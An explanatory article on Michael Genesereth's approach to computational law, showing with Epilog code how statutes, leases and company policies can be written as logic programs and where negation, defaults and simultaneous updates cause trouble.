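# Michael Genesereth's method of encoding regulations as logic programs

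## What Genesereth proposes and the tools he built for it

Computational law is the branch of legal informatics (the study of information technology in law) that deals with automating legal reasoning. Researchers have worked on it since at least the 1970s. Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has argued for one approach to it for about two decades. According to Stanford Law School's profile, *Michael Genesereth*, he also holds a courtesy appointment in law and is research director of CodeX, the university's centre for legal informatics. He proposes encoding statutes, company policies and contracts as rules in a formal logical language, so that a computer can apply them to the facts of a case and return an answer.

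Genesereth starts from the problem that people often cannot find out what the rules require of them. In *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, the edited text of a conference lecture, Genesereth (2021) describes flood damage to his own house. Page 32 of his insurance contract covered water damage, but he learned from the adjuster that page 112 withdrew the cover under various conditions "due to flood water". He considers this an information-processing problem and therefore thinks software can ease it.

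Genesereth puts compliance management first among the uses, which he defines in CodeX's *What is Computational Law?* (2021) as developing and deploying computer systems that can assess, facilitate or enforce compliance with rules and regulations. The rules need not come from a government. His examples include building codes and export restrictions, but also insurance covenants, delivery schedules, travel-expense policies and the rules of games. Stanford students already plan their degrees on an electronic worksheet of this kind, which shows each requirement in red until their chosen courses satisfy it.

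Genesereth's stock example is TurboTax, Intuit's program for preparing American tax returns, which computes the tax due from the user's figures and fills in the forms. In *Computational Law*, a talk to journalists, he adds that it can justify a result by referring the user to the relevant part of the tax code. He contrasts it with Westlaw and LexisNexis, which he described in 2021 as services that find legal documents and leave a human specialist to read and apply them. In the Hammurabi lecture he sums up the difference as "Answers, not documents!" TurboTax is good evidence that millions of people will let software apply legal rules to their affairs, but weaker evidence for Genesereth's own method, because he does not say how Intuit wrote it, and a program can apply tax law without being a logic program.

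### Facts, rules and queries

A logic program is a set of sentences in symbolic logic that describe some part of the world. A general-purpose interpreter works out what follows from them, whereas a conventional program lists steps for the machine to carry out. In his online Stanford University course *Logic Programming*, Genesereth illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a building. The conventional program tells the robot to go forward a certain distance, turn, and go forward again, while the logic program consists of a map, a starting point and a destination.

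The course's standing example is kinship. A *relation* is a property of things or a connection between them, such as one person's being the parent of another. A *fact* is a simple statement that a relation holds of named things, and a *dataset* is the set of facts that count as true at a given moment. The following six facts make up a small dataset in Epilog, the programming language Genesereth developed for this work:

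```
parent(art,bea)    parent(art,bob)
parent(bea,cat)    parent(bea,coe)
parent(bob,cal)    parent(bob,cam)
```

Art is the parent of Bea and Bob, Bea of Cat and Coe, Bob of Cal and Cam. Someone who also wanted to record grandparents could type in four more facts by hand, but would then have to remember to correct them whenever a parent fact changed. A single *rule* does the job better:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- parent(X,Y) & parent(Y,Z)
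```

The capital letters are *variables*. Each can stand for anything, so long as it stands for the same thing throughout the rule. The conclusion comes before the `:-` sign and the conditions come after it, joined by `&`, which means "and". In English, X is the grandparent of Z if X is the parent of some Y and that Y is the parent of Z.

A *query* is a question put to the dataset and the rules together. If it names everyone involved, the answer is yes or no. If it contains variables, the answer consists of all the values that make it true. The grandparent rule therefore answers four different questions, depending on where the variables go:

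| Question | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Art the grandparent of Cal? | `grandparent(art,cal)` | Yes |
| Who are Art's grandchildren? | `grandparent(art,Z)` | Cal, Cam, Cat, Coe |
| Who are Cal's grandparents? | `grandparent(X,cal)` | Art |
| Who is a grandparent of whom? | `grandparent(X,Z)` | Art, of Cal, Cam, Cat and Coe |

For the second, the interpreter replaces X with Art, looks for facts that match `parent(art,Y)`, and finds Bob and Bea. It then looks for Bob's and Bea's children, and the four it finds are the answer.

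Genesereth tells his students in *Datasets* that datasets are complete, a convention that matters a good deal for legal use. Whatever is neither in the dataset nor derivable from it by the rules counts as false, and "there are no unknowns". If a clerk forgot to enter `parent(bob,cal)`, the system would answer that Art is not Cal's grandparent, without indicating that anything was missing.

### From circuits to commerce

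Genesereth and Ginsberg (1985) used the grandparent example in *Logic Programming* to explain what they called "programming by description". The programmer writes down what is true of a subject, and an inference procedure that is the same for every subject determines which operations to perform.

Their longer example was an electronic circuit, a one-bit adder with five logic gates. As in the kinship case, they used one description for several tasks, here ones an engineer might actually face. From it they derived the circuit's outputs for given inputs, a list of suspect gates when an output was wrong, and a test to tell the suspects apart. With inputs of 1, 0 and 1, the first output should be 0. If a technician reads 1 instead, and the wiring is sound, at least one of two particular gates is broken.

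In *Computational Law*, a paper for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, Love and Genesereth (2005) applied automated reasoning to legal rules, which the 1985 article had not discussed. Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues had already encoded parts of the British Nationality Act as a logic program in the 1980s. Love and Genesereth argued that the time was right because computers need facts to apply rules to, and online commerce had begun to supply such facts in a form that machines could process. If rules referred explicitly to those data, software could show businesses and individuals how the law affected their transactions. The paper's version of computational law covered laws, regulations, contract terms and business rules only as they applied to electronic transactions, a restriction that Genesereth's later definition drops.

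### The case against conventional code

Genesereth concedes a fair amount to conventional programming in languages such as C and Java. In the Hammurabi lecture he grants that the resulting systems are usually efficient, that plenty of programmers can do the work, and that the profession has well-established practices for managing such projects. (He also considered software that reads legal text directly, and thought it impractical in 2021.)

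Genesereth objects that a conventional program gives the computer instructions without recording the assumptions behind them, and mixes the content of a regulation with unrelated details such as variable declarations. He argues that such programs are expensive to write and maintain, and hard to verify. Someone writing a logic program does not have to choose data structures or algorithms, so there is less to write and less to rewrite when the rules change. Two sets of rules should also be easier to combine, because neither contains arbitrary technical choices that could conflict with the other's. That would help in building regulation, where city, county, state and federal requirements can all apply to one house.

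Genesereth also claims that logic programs are more adaptable than conventional code. If a corridor is unexpectedly closed, the robot with a map can pick another route, while the robot with a list of movements is stuck. One set of rules can also serve several tasks. His legal example is a company rule that managers and their subordinates may not share an office. The interpreter can use this rule both to detect violations and to suggest room assignments that avoid them. With conventional code, he says, a company would need separate programs for checking and planning.

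The last benefit he lists is explanation. The interpreter reaches a conclusion by chaining facts and rules together, and it can show the user that chain. *Logic Programming*, the slides for the course's opening lecture, gives an example from Portico, a prototype for checking building plans from Symbium, a company Genesereth co-founded. The system rejects a plan because the building's shadow line is 262 cm and the limit is 240 cm. If the user asks where the 262 comes from, the system can show that the building is 462 cm high and stands 200 cm from the boundary, so a 45-degree line from its highest point reaches 262 cm into the neighbour's yard. If the user asks about the 240, it cites the limit for zone R-1, where the parcel lies.

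Versatility and explanation are properties of Genesereth's method, and anyone can confirm them on a small example. Whether logic programs are also quicker to write, easier to amend and easier to learn depends on how people fare with them, and Genesereth has argued for these advantages without measuring them. He tells his students that logic programming is easier to learn than conventional programming ("Think spreadsheets") and that expert programmers often have more trouble with it than novices, but he gives no figures for either claim. He also cites no controlled comparison on legal rules, such as having two teams encode the same regulation, one in Java and one in Epilog, and recording the hours, the errors and the work needed for the next amendment.

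Genesereth and Ginsberg themselves gave a reason to be cautious about the idea that authors can ignore the machine. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works through a rule's conditions in the order the programmer wrote them. To find Art's grandchildren, it lists Art's children and then their children, which is quick. To find Coe's grandparents with the same rule, it lists every parent and child in the dataset and checks whether each child is Coe's parent. Nobody would notice the delay with six facts, but it could be long with a national population register. Genesereth and Ginsberg described a trade-off between "cognitive cost for the programmer and computational cost for the machine", and observed that most Prolog programmers order their conditions with care. The problem has not gone away entirely, since Stanford University's course still devotes part of a chapter to writing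 queries so that solutions take less computation to find.

The two also thought that logic programming might become the dominant programming methodology "in the next century", which has not happened. Genesereth's slides list some "non-successes" for the approach, including natural language processing and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1980s government programme to build computers around logic programming.

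### Epilog and its companions

Epilog implements what Genesereth calls dynamic logic programming, which combines two kinds of definition. *View definitions* are rules, like the grandparent rule, that define a new relation without changing any facts. *Operation definitions* specify which facts an action removes and which it adds. Epilog's syntax is almost identical to that of the older languages Datalog, which is used mainly to query databases, and Prolog, which dates from 1972. In expressive power, Datalog is a subset of Prolog, and Prolog is a subset of Epilog.

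Epilog's main novelty is how it handles changes to stored facts. According to Stanford University's *Epilog* page, a Prolog programmer makes these changes by placing commands among the conditions of a definition, so asking a question can change the data. Epilog keeps such changes out of view definitions and puts them in separate rules.

All three languages are less expressive than answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which one set of rules may have several acceptable solutions. Genesereth accepts this restriction deliberately. Suppose a contract gives each of two partners, Ann and Ben, priority unless the other already has it. An answer set program would have two solutions, one giving priority to Ann and the other to Ben. Stanford University's course avoids such cases by using only *stratified* rules, which can be arranged in layers so that "not" applies only to relations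 settled in a lower layer. A stratified set of rules yields exactly one set of conclusions from a given dataset.

In the notation of 1985 one could write that if Art is Bob's parent, then he is Bob's father or Bob's mother. Epilog does not allow this, because each rule has a single conclusion, which cannot contain an "or". Genesereth defends the restriction on the grounds that programs in the weaker languages are "computationally better behaved" and in most cases more practical, and that beginners find the languages easier to understand. Getting one definite answer is clearly useful in a system that has to tell a homeowner whether a plan is legal. But where a legal text supports two readings, somebody has to choose between them before writing the rules, or else write two programs.

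Genesereth and Vinay Chaudhri, also of Stanford, set out the approach in a textbook, *Introduction to Logic Programming* (2020). The current online course has four units. Unit 1 gives an overview and introduces datasets, Unit 2 covers queries and transitions between datasets, Unit 3 covers logic programs themselves, and Unit 4 covers constraints, planning and more advanced forms of computational logic.

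Students and developers write their rules in Sierra, a browser-based editor. Stanford University's *Introductory Tour of Sierra* uses a game of noughts and crosses as its example. When the user marks a cell by editing a fact, an open query window listing the empty cells updates automatically, much as a spreadsheet would. A trace tool shows the steps the interpreter took to answer a query. Another tool warns of common errors, including rules that are not stratified and rules that are not *safe*, meaning that some variable in them is not tied to known things by a positive condition. These tools check the form of a rule, so a rule can pass every check and still misstate the statute. Developers who want to build their own systems can use EpilogJS, a JavaScript library that processes Epilog data and rules in web pages and standalone applications.

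## Writing definitions, prohibitions and exceptions as rules

To encode a regulation, an author first chooses the relations that describe a case, then states the facts, defines the legal concepts in terms of those relations, and defines what is illegal. Genesereth goes through these steps in his talk to journalists, using the company rule that no manager may share an office with a direct subordinate. He uses simplified English there, but the rule translates easily into Epilog.

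### The office rule

The rule depends on who manages whom and who sits where, so the author needs two relations and six facts:

```
manages(john,ken)    manages(john,kat)
office(john,22)      office(ken,22)
office(jill,24)      office(kat,24)
```

Nobody has to enter who shares with whom, because that follows from the room assignments:

```
officemate(X,Y) :- office(X,Z) & office(Y,Z) & distinct(X,Y)
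```

The built-in relation `distinct` holds of any two different things, and without it everyone would be their own officemate. The prohibition is one more definition:

```
illegal(X,Y) :- manages(X,Y) & officemate(X,Y)
```

Genesereth's English version of the rule concludes only "that is illegal". The logic version has two variables in its conclusion, so the answer also identifies the people involved. The interpreter treats `illegal` like any other relation, so naming it `purple` instead would not change the results.

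The room facts give two pairs of officemates, John and Ken in room 22 and Jill and Kat in room 24. John manages Ken, so `illegal(john,ken)` follows. Kat's manager is John, who sits elsewhere, so room 24 is in order and there is exactly one violation. Its derivation forms a tree:

```
illegal(john,ken)
    manages(john,ken)          fact
    officemate(john,ken)       by the officemate rule
        office(john,22)        fact
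        office(ken,22)         fact
        distinct(john,ken)     built in
```

Genesereth would show users such a tree a little at a time, as in the Portico example, so Ken would see the two room facts only if he asked why he and John count as officemates. A finding of compliance has no such tree, so if Jill asks why she may share with Kat, the system can only report that it tried every way of deriving a violation and all failed.

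The rule can also help with planning. Suppose John stays in room 22 and Jill in room 24, and the company has to place Ken and Kat:

| Ken | Kat | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | John with Ken, John with Kat |
| 22 | 24 | John with Ken |
| 24 | 22 | John with Kat |
| 24 | 24 | None |

Only the last arrangement is legal. (The published version of the talk prints the second row as the solution, which is the arrangement that broke the rule to begin with.)

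The rule does not generate these arrangements by itself. The same difficulty arises in Stanford University's course, in an exercise on colouring a map so that neighbouring regions differ. The slides first show a rule that colours one region at a time, then replace it with a single query that has six variables, one per region, and lists the pairs that must be distinct. An office planner written that way would restate the prohibition inside the query. A planner could reuse the rule by adding each candidate arrangement to the facts and then querying `illegal`, but ten people and ten rooms already give ten billion candidates. Genesereth accepts that planning is harder than checking for this reason.

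Hypothetical facts also expose rules that nobody can obey together. In Genesereth's example, every project has a manager and subordinates, and all staff on a project called Skunkworks must work in one common room. If an imaginary Skunkworks manager `m` and subordinate `s` are both placed in room `r`, the office rule yields `illegal(m,s)`. The names are arbitrary, so the result holds for any such pair, and no further fact could remove the violation because neither rule contains a "not". The company therefore cannot run Skunkworks without breaking one of its rules. A person or a separate program must set up the imaginary case, because an Epilog rule cannot assert that some unnamed manager exists.

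An `illegal` relation suits prohibitions that people are able to break. Others limit an official's powers. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, the Secretary of State may deprive certain people of citizenship, but shall not do so "unless he is satisfied" that their remaining citizens is not conducive to the public good. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, warns against a tempting translation: if the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, then he is satisfied. A computer would then infer the minister's state of mind from his order, and the rule would not constrain him at all. Kowalski moves the condition into the rules that grant the power:

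```
may_deprive(X) :- deprivation_ground(X) & minister_satisfied(X)
```

An author could instead write an `illegal` rule for orders that the minister makes without being satisfied. The system would then record a breach, whereas under Kowalski's version it would find no power to make the order. The author has to know which of these legal consequences applies under the statute.

### An exception with "not"

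Genesereth's example of a needlessly difficult text is a clause from the University of Michigan's student lease, a single sentence of more than a hundred words. It lists grounds on which the university may end the lease with 30 days' notice, and then a set of cases in which "a maximum of 24 hours notice would be sufficient". In Epilog, where `~` means "not", it might look like this:

```
ground(L) :- signed_early(L) & ineligible(L)
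ground(L) :- signed_early(L) & failed_to_enrol(L)
ground(L) :- left_university(L)
ground(L) :- broke_lease(L)
ground(L) :- broke_hall_rules(L)
ground(L) :- health_reasons(L)

urgent(L) :- danger(L)
urgent(L) :- drug_trade(L)
urgent(L) :- no_longer_enrolled(L)
urgent(L) :- weapons(L)
urgent(L) :- false_alarm(L)

notice(L,days30)  :- ground(L) & ~urgent(L)
notice(L,hours24) :- urgent(L)
```

Each alternative joined by "or" in the English becomes a separate rule with the same conclusion. The rules apply the condition about signing the lease before enrolment only to the two grounds about enrolment, although grammatically it could apply to the whole list. Allen and Saxon reached this reading in 1984, and Kowalski, Davila and Calejo wrote it as a logic program in *Logical English for legal applications*.

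The last rule also reflects a choice to allow 24 hours' notice in any urgent case, whether or not one of the six grounds exists. If a ceiling became unsafe through no fault of the tenant, the university could end the lease the next day. An author who thinks the urgent cases only shorten the notice for an existing ground would add `ground(L)` to that rule.

Writing the clause out this way shows that both notice periods can apply to the same student. Leaving the university is a ground for termination, which suggests 30 days' notice. But a student who has left is presumably no longer enrolled, and that is on the urgent list, which gives 24 hours. If the author adds a rule that students who have left are not enrolled, they all get 24 hours' notice. Without that rule, a clerk who records only that a student has left will get an answer of 30 days. The clause does not settle which period applies,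 so somebody has to ask the university what it meant.

### Safe and stratified rules

One easily missed error in rules that contain "not" is leaving a variable unrestricted. For example, shortening the 30-day rule to `notice(L,days30) :- ~urgent(L)` would grant notice to everything in the system that is not urgent, including room 22. A rule is safe if and only if every variable in its conclusion appears in a positive condition, and every variable under a "not" appears in an earlier positive condition.

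An unsafe "not" can also produce the wrong answer without looking absurd. Suppose Art is Bob's parent, Bob is Cal's parent, and someone wants to find people who have a childless child:

```
goal(X) :- parent(X,Y) & ~parent(Y,Z)
```

The answer should be Bob alone, but the rule is satisfied if there is anyone who is not Y's child, so it also returns Art (Bob, for instance, is not his own child). The safe version replaces the last condition with `~exists(Z,parent(Y,Z))`, which means that Y has no children. Legal texts often include such conditions, for example having no dependants or no previous convictions.

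The other danger is circularity, which stratified rules avoid. The lease rules need two layers, with `ground` and `urgent` below and `notice` above. The interpreter applies the lower rules to the facts until they yield nothing new, and only then applies the upper ones.

Suppose the dataset contains only the fact that Sam has left the university. The lower layer gives `ground(sam)` but not `urgent(sam)`, so the upper layer gives 30 days. If a clerk adds that Sam turned in a false alarm, the lower layer also gives `urgent(sam)`, and the answer changes to 24 hours. The layers must be evaluated in order because the rules alone also allow a world in which Sam's case is urgent for no reason and he gets 24 hours. The interpreter excludes that world by working out which cases are urgent before it evaluates `~urgent`.

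No layering is possible for two tax reliefs that are each available only to firms without the other, an arrangement much like Ann and Ben's priority clause:

```
relief_a(X) :- firm(X) & ~relief_b(X)
relief_b(X) :- firm(X) & ~relief_a(X)
```

The relations for relief A and relief B would each have to be in a lower layer than the other. Software can easily detect this defect. *Principles of scalable data management* (Gatterbauer, 2023) explains that a program can be stratified exactly when no relation depends on itself through a "not". Fixing the defect requires a legal decision. If the firm may choose between the reliefs, the rule author can make relief B depend on a recorded election and leave relief A as the default.

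McCarty, an emeritus professor of computer science and law at Rutgers University, argues in *A Language for Legal Discourse Is All You Need* that a well-drafted statute should never contain unstratified rules. This is a standard for drafters, and anyone who encodes existing law will have to handle statutes that don't meet it.

Stratified rules also run faster than Genesereth suggests to his students. He warns them that recursive rules, which define a relation partly in terms of itself (as in a definition of "ancestor"), may take time exponential in the size of the data. Stratified Datalog takes only polynomial time, a standard result that Gatterbauer gives. If the data contain *n* things and no relation connects more than *k* of them, each relation has at most *n*<sup>*k*</sup> possible facts. Every pass through the rules either adds a fact or finishes the layer, so the number of passes cannot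 exceed the number of possible facts by much. For a fixed statute, *k* stays the same however many cases arrive, so exponential growth appears only if the rules grow too. The guarantee no longer holds if rules can build new compound terms without limit, which Epilog permits and plain Datalog does not. For answer set programs, which would accept the two tax reliefs, finding a solution is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

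### Missing facts and the burden of proof

Because Epilog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, every condition places a burden of proof on somebody. Under the lease rules, a university that wants to give 24 hours' notice must get one of the urgent cases into the dataset. Once a ground exists, the student gets 30 days without proving anything. If the author had replaced `~urgent(L)` with a positive condition such as `shown_harmless(L)`, the student would have had to prove it. A lawyer might describe both versions as "30 days unless the case is urgent", although they place the burden on different parties.

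The convention cannot represent standards of proof. A clerk who thinks it 60 per cent likely that Sam turned in the false alarm must either enter the fact or leave it out. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes a language called PROLEG that treats proof more directly. Its conclusions have default values when there is no evidence, so it can reason about issues governed by burdens of proof.

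A rule can be safe and stratified and still put the burden on the wrong side. The British Nationality Act provides that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom shall, "unless the contrary is shown", be deemed to have been born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country. Leaving aside the place of birth, an author might write:

```
citizen(X) :- foundling(X) & ~unqualified(X)
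unqualified(X) :- foundling(X) & ~qualifying_parent(X)
```

If nobody knows who the parents are, the system cannot derive that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby is unqualified and refuses citizenship. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) point out in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that this is the opposite of what the Act is meant to do. The Act's wording calls for two kinds of "not": the system should *fail to show* that the baby was *in fact not* born to a qualifying parent. They therefore rewrote the inner "not" as a positive condition, under which a baby counts as unqualified only if both parents are known and neither was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth.

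They also noticed that if the parents turned up later and proved unqualified, the program would withdraw the child's citizenship, a possibility the Act does not provide for.

Kowalski later suggested a safeguard that would require authors to declare that they had given every rule for a relation before anyone could use "not" with it. This would be useful for a concept like citizenship, which other legislation might also confer. Epilog treats the rules for every relation as complete without any declaration.

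### The British Nationality Act program

Sergot and his colleagues at Imperial College London chose the Act to test whether Prolog's form of logic could express real legislation. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages over two months in 1983, without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would require about 500 rules and ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They tested the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people.

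Much of the Act was easy to write as rules. Citizenship by birth needed little more than conditions on the place, the date and the parents. For exceptions, the group defined a relation for people whom a later subsection prevented from becoming citizens, and put "not" in front of it in the general rule, much as the lease rules do with `urgent`. They found less ambiguity than they had expected. They could even encode ministerial discretion. Where the Secretary of State could accept six years in place of twelve months if he thought fit, they wrote one rule for the standard case and another that applied only if he had decided to do so.

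References from one provision to another caused more work. One subsection applies to people who are not citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)", so the group had to revise the earlier rules to record the section under which each person became a citizen. A later section allows children to become legitimate when their parents marry, so being someone's parent now depended on the date, and the group had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

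The team that encoded the British Nationality Act had particular trouble with a clause about people who would have become citizens "but for" having died or renounced their citizenship. They wrote separate rules for the dead, which they called "extremely tedious". They also wrote that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy to make was "largely a matter of luck". This counts against the claim that logic programs are easy to amend, at least when a change affects a relation that many rules share. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, a 1987 paper by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues in the same group, confirmed that the Act had been harder to encode than expected, mainly because of its scale. Even so, they considered the Act "atypically amenable" to the approach because it was relatively short, clearly written and self-contained.

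In his talk, Genesereth acknowledges three of the difficulties: officials' beliefs, defaults, and cross-references within the law. He says later work has "largely" dealt with them through well-understood extensions, but he does not name the extensions or say which ones Epilog includes. The table below compares some extensions that researchers have proposed with what an author can do in Epilog. It also covers the clause about the dead, which Genesereth does not mention.

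| Wording in the Act | Possible extension | What an Epilog author can do |
|---|---|---|
| "unless the contrary is shown" | A second "not", for things proved false | Define the opposite as a separate relation |
| "the Secretary of State is satisfied that" | Operators for knowledge and belief | Record his decision as a fact |
| "as defined in subsection (1)" | Rules that refer to other rules | Include the section number in the conclusion |
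| "would have done so but for his having died" | Reasoning from an altered set of facts | Write separate rules for people who died |

The right-hand column lists the workarounds of the 1980s. A condition in Epilog must be a plain relation or its "not", and a conclusion cannot be negative, so Epilog has neither the second "not" nor the belief operators. Compound terms help a little, since an author can write `satisfied(minister,good_character(peter))` to store what the minister believes, but nothing about Peter's character follows from it without a further rule. Genesereth's reply therefore holds much better for logic programming as a field than for his own language. The workarounds may well be good enough for a system that only decides individual cases, as the Imperial College program did.

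### Default logic and obligation operators

Statutes usually state a general case first and its exceptions later, sometimes pages later. The American tax code lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph substitutes $500,000 for certain married couples, and another does the same for some surviving spouses. In Epilog the general rule has to mention its exceptions:

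```
cap(X,500000) :- sale(X) & raised_cap(X)
cap(X,250000) :- sale(X) & ~raised_cap(X)
```

An author who encoded the general paragraph first would have to go back and add `~raised_cap(X)`. Without it, the system would return both figures for a married couple and give no warning. Once the condition is in place, a further exception takes only one new rule for `raised_cap`.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala around this pattern. It uses *default logic*, in which a conclusion follows from its precondition unless an exception blocks it, and a ranking decides which default prevails when several apply. A programmer can write each rule beside the paragraph it encodes and mark the later rule as an exception to the earlier one. Grimmelmann argues that languages like Prolog need "cumbersome circumlocutions" to do this, because in classical logic a new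 fact can never defeat an earlier conclusion. That explanation does not fit Epilog, where Sam's false alarm defeated the conclusion that he gets 30 days. The complaint about awkwardness is still fair, and it matters most for a statute that the legislature keeps amending.

McCarty's Language for Legal Discourse adds operators for what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted, each of which applies to an action under a condition. Forbidding an action forbids every way of performing it, so a ban on smoking covers smoking a pipe. Someone encoding the ban in Epilog would need to add a rule stating that anyone who smokes a pipe is smoking.

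McCarty also distinguishes an explicit permission from the mere absence of a prohibition. With only an `illegal` relation, whatever the rules do not forbid is allowed. That is right for much of criminal law but wrong for, say, a controlled laboratory, where staff may do only what someone has authorised. An Epilog author can reverse the default by hand:

```
illegal(X,A) :- does(X,A) & ~permitted(X,A)
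```

This is probably enough for checking compliance, since the system only needs to recognise breaches. McCarty's operators would be more useful for reasoning about the duties themselves, such as whether one follows from another. But he has never written an interpreter for his whole language or encoded a complete statute in it, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on one.

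## Writing procedures that change the facts

View definitions describe a case at a single moment, but regulations also govern how a case moves from one state to the next, as when people file applications, officials grant permits and inspectors revoke licences. A view definition cannot express these transitions because it never changes a fact.

Genesereth, in *Operation Definitions*, a lecture from his Stanford course, handles change with operation rules. Each has an action, the conditions under which the action does something, and its effects. In the company from the office rule, moving someone to another room might look like this:

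```
move(P,R) :: office(P,S) ==> ~office(P,S) & office(P,R)
```

If P is in room S and someone moves P to room R, the interpreter removes the fact that P is in S and adds the fact that P is in R. The symbol `~` means "remove" to the right of the arrow, but still means "not" among the conditions. Executing `move(ken,24)` takes Ken out of his manager's room, so `illegal(john,ken)` no longer follows.

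An operation's conditions may use defined relations such as `officemate`, but its effects may change only stored facts. To remove `illegal(john,ken)`, which is derived from stored facts, an operation must move at least one of the two men.

### What happens in one step

The interpreter can execute one action or several together. Either way it does the following:

1. It finds the *active* rule instances. These are rules with names in place of their variables, whose action somebody is executing and whose conditions all hold in the current dataset.
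2. It collects their effects. An effect may itself be an action, in which case the interpreter looks for active instances of that action too, and continues until no new action appears.
3. It removes every fact that the collected effects say to remove.
4. It adds every fact that they say to add.

Two rules are enough for a revocation that spreads from a licence to its sublicences:

```
revoke(L) :: licence(L) ==> ~licence(L)
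revoke(L) :: sublicence(M,L) ==> revoke(M)
```

Suppose licence `a` has a sublicence `b`, which has a sublicence `c`. Revoking `a` produces a removal and a new action, `revoke(b)`. That action produces another removal and `revoke(c)`, which produces the last removal and no further action. After that, the interpreter deletes all three licences together. If a clerk had wrongly entered `a` as a sublicence of `c`, the process would still end, because `revoke(a)` would already be in the collection.

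The interpreter tests all conditions on the old dataset, including the conditions of actions that other actions trigger. For example, if granting a licence triggers a `notify` action that applies only to licence holders, no notice goes out, because the applicant does not hold a licence until the step is over.

Genesereth illustrates the principle by swapping two values. If `x` is 3 and `y` is 4, a conventional program that sets `x` to `y` and then `y` to `x` ends with 4 and 4, since the second instruction reads the new `x`. The programmer needs a third variable to hold the old value. Epilog needs only one rule:

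```
swap :: val(x,A) & val(y,B) ==>
  ~val(x,A) & ~val(y,B) & val(x,B) & val(y,A)
```

The interpreter reads both old values before it changes either, so `x` becomes 4 and `y` becomes 3. It also removes old facts before it adds new ones. If both values are 3, it removes two facts and adds the same two back. If it added first, `x` and `y` would end up with no value.

### Prolog and production systems

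A Prolog programmer changes the data with the commands `assert` and `retract`, which take effect as soon as the interpreter reaches them. Bonner and Kifer, in *The State of Change*, a survey of logical approaches to updates, give the example of a buyer who must pay a seller and then a broker. If the buyer's account covers the price but not the commission as well, the second payment fails. A database system would then undo the first payment, but Prolog leaves it in place because the interpreter does not reverse such changes when it backtracks to look for another solution. Bonner and Kifer observe that the outcome depends heavily on the order of the rules, and that such programs are often the hardest Prolog programs to write correctly.

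Even in Epilog, the purchase is safe only if the author writes it correctly. Suppose the account holds 100, the price is 90 and the commission is 20, and the author writes the purchase as an action that triggers two separate payments. Both payments pass, because the interpreter compares each with the old balance of 100. It then removes that balance and adds two new ones, 10 and 80. The author should write a single rule that makes both payments only if the account covers the total of 110. Either all the effects of that rule instance happen or none do, which is the guarantee that Prolog lacks.

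CodeX's *What You'll Be Building*, a guide for people encoding insurance contracts, describes Epilog as used in that work as very similar to Prolog but "without cut and assert/retract". (Cut is a command that stops Prolog from looking for alternatives.) Stanford University's textbook calls Prolog a subset of Epilog, which cannot be true of these commands but is consistent with the guide if the textbook means Prolog's core of facts and rules. Anyone moving a Prolog program to Epilog would have to rewrite the parts that rely on these commands.

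Production systems, an older technique for programming with condition-action rules, differ from Epilog in another way. They choose one active rule instance, carry it out, and start again with the changed data. Genesereth, in *Transitions*, compares the two on a rule that adds 10 to a number. If the numbers are three fees that a council wants to raise, the results are:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
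|---|---|---|---|
| Production system | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30 | 30 |
| Epilog | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 50 |

The production system raises the lowest fee to 20, which the dataset already contains, so two fees become one. Epilog raises all three at once.

Rules that reverse each other must also run at the same time. In Genesereth's version of noughts and crosses, one rule passes the turn from X to O and another passes it from O to X. If the interpreter applied them one after the other, X would get the turn straight back.

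### Two approvals for one pitch

Simultaneous execution has its own traps, which an invented example can show. A council lets market pitches to one trader each. Ann and Ben have both applied for pitch 7, with receipt numbers 101 and 102:

```
pending(ann,p7,101)    pending(ben,p7,102)

taken(S) :- permit(A,S)

approve(A,S) :: pending(A,S,N) & ~taken(S) ==>
  ~pending(A,S,N) & permit(A,S)
```

If a clerk approves Ann today and Ben tomorrow, Ann gets pitch 7 and Ben's approval has no effect. But if the system processes both approvals in the same step, the interpreter tests each on the old dataset, in which the pitch is free, so both succeed and the council issues two permits for it.

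The author cannot add a condition such as "unless the clerk is also approving someone else", because conditions refer to facts and not to the other actions in the step. One remedy is to have the surrounding software execute approvals one at a time, but then the order in which they reach the system decides who wins. It is better to put the priority into the rules:

```
behind(A,S) :- pending(A,S,N) & pending(B,S,M) &
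  leq(M,N) & distinct(M,N)

approve(A,S) :: pending(A,S,N) & ~taken(S) & ~behind(A,S) ==>
  ~pending(A,S,N) & permit(A,S)
```

The built-in relation `leq` means "less than or equal to", so an applicant is behind if another applicant has a lower receipt number for the same pitch. Now only Ann's approval succeeds, even if both arrive together. The council also has to remove incomplete applications, since an early one that nobody can approve would block everyone behind it.

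Ben will not receive a refusal under these rules. An action without an active instance changes nothing and produces no error, so the author needs another `approve` rule to record a refusal when the pitch is taken.

In Genesereth's noughts-and-crosses program, by contrast, the rule for marking a cell does not require the cell to be empty, and a separate relation lists the legal moves. If a player illegally marks a cell the opponent has already taken, the cell then contains both an X and an O. As with the minister's powers under the British Nationality Act, whoever encodes the law has to know whether it makes an unauthorised act ineffective or only treats it as a breach. If the act is ineffective, the operation itself needs a condition that the act is authorised.

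### A revocation that disappears

Suppose the council also runs two rules at the end of each year. One revokes the licence of any trader with an offence, and the other grants a licence to everyone who has paid the fee:

```
year_end :: licence(P) & offence(P) ==> ~licence(P)
year_end :: fee_paid(P) ==> licence(P)
```

Rosa has a licence, an offence and a receipt for the fee, so both rules apply to her. The interpreter removes her licence and then adds it again, so she keeps it, and nothing in the resulting dataset shows that one of the rules revoked it. Genesereth presents the same pattern with abstract letters under the heading "Weird Case". Removing facts before adding them made the swap work, but here that order decides whether Rosa keeps her licence, which is a question of policy that the rules' author probably didn't notice.

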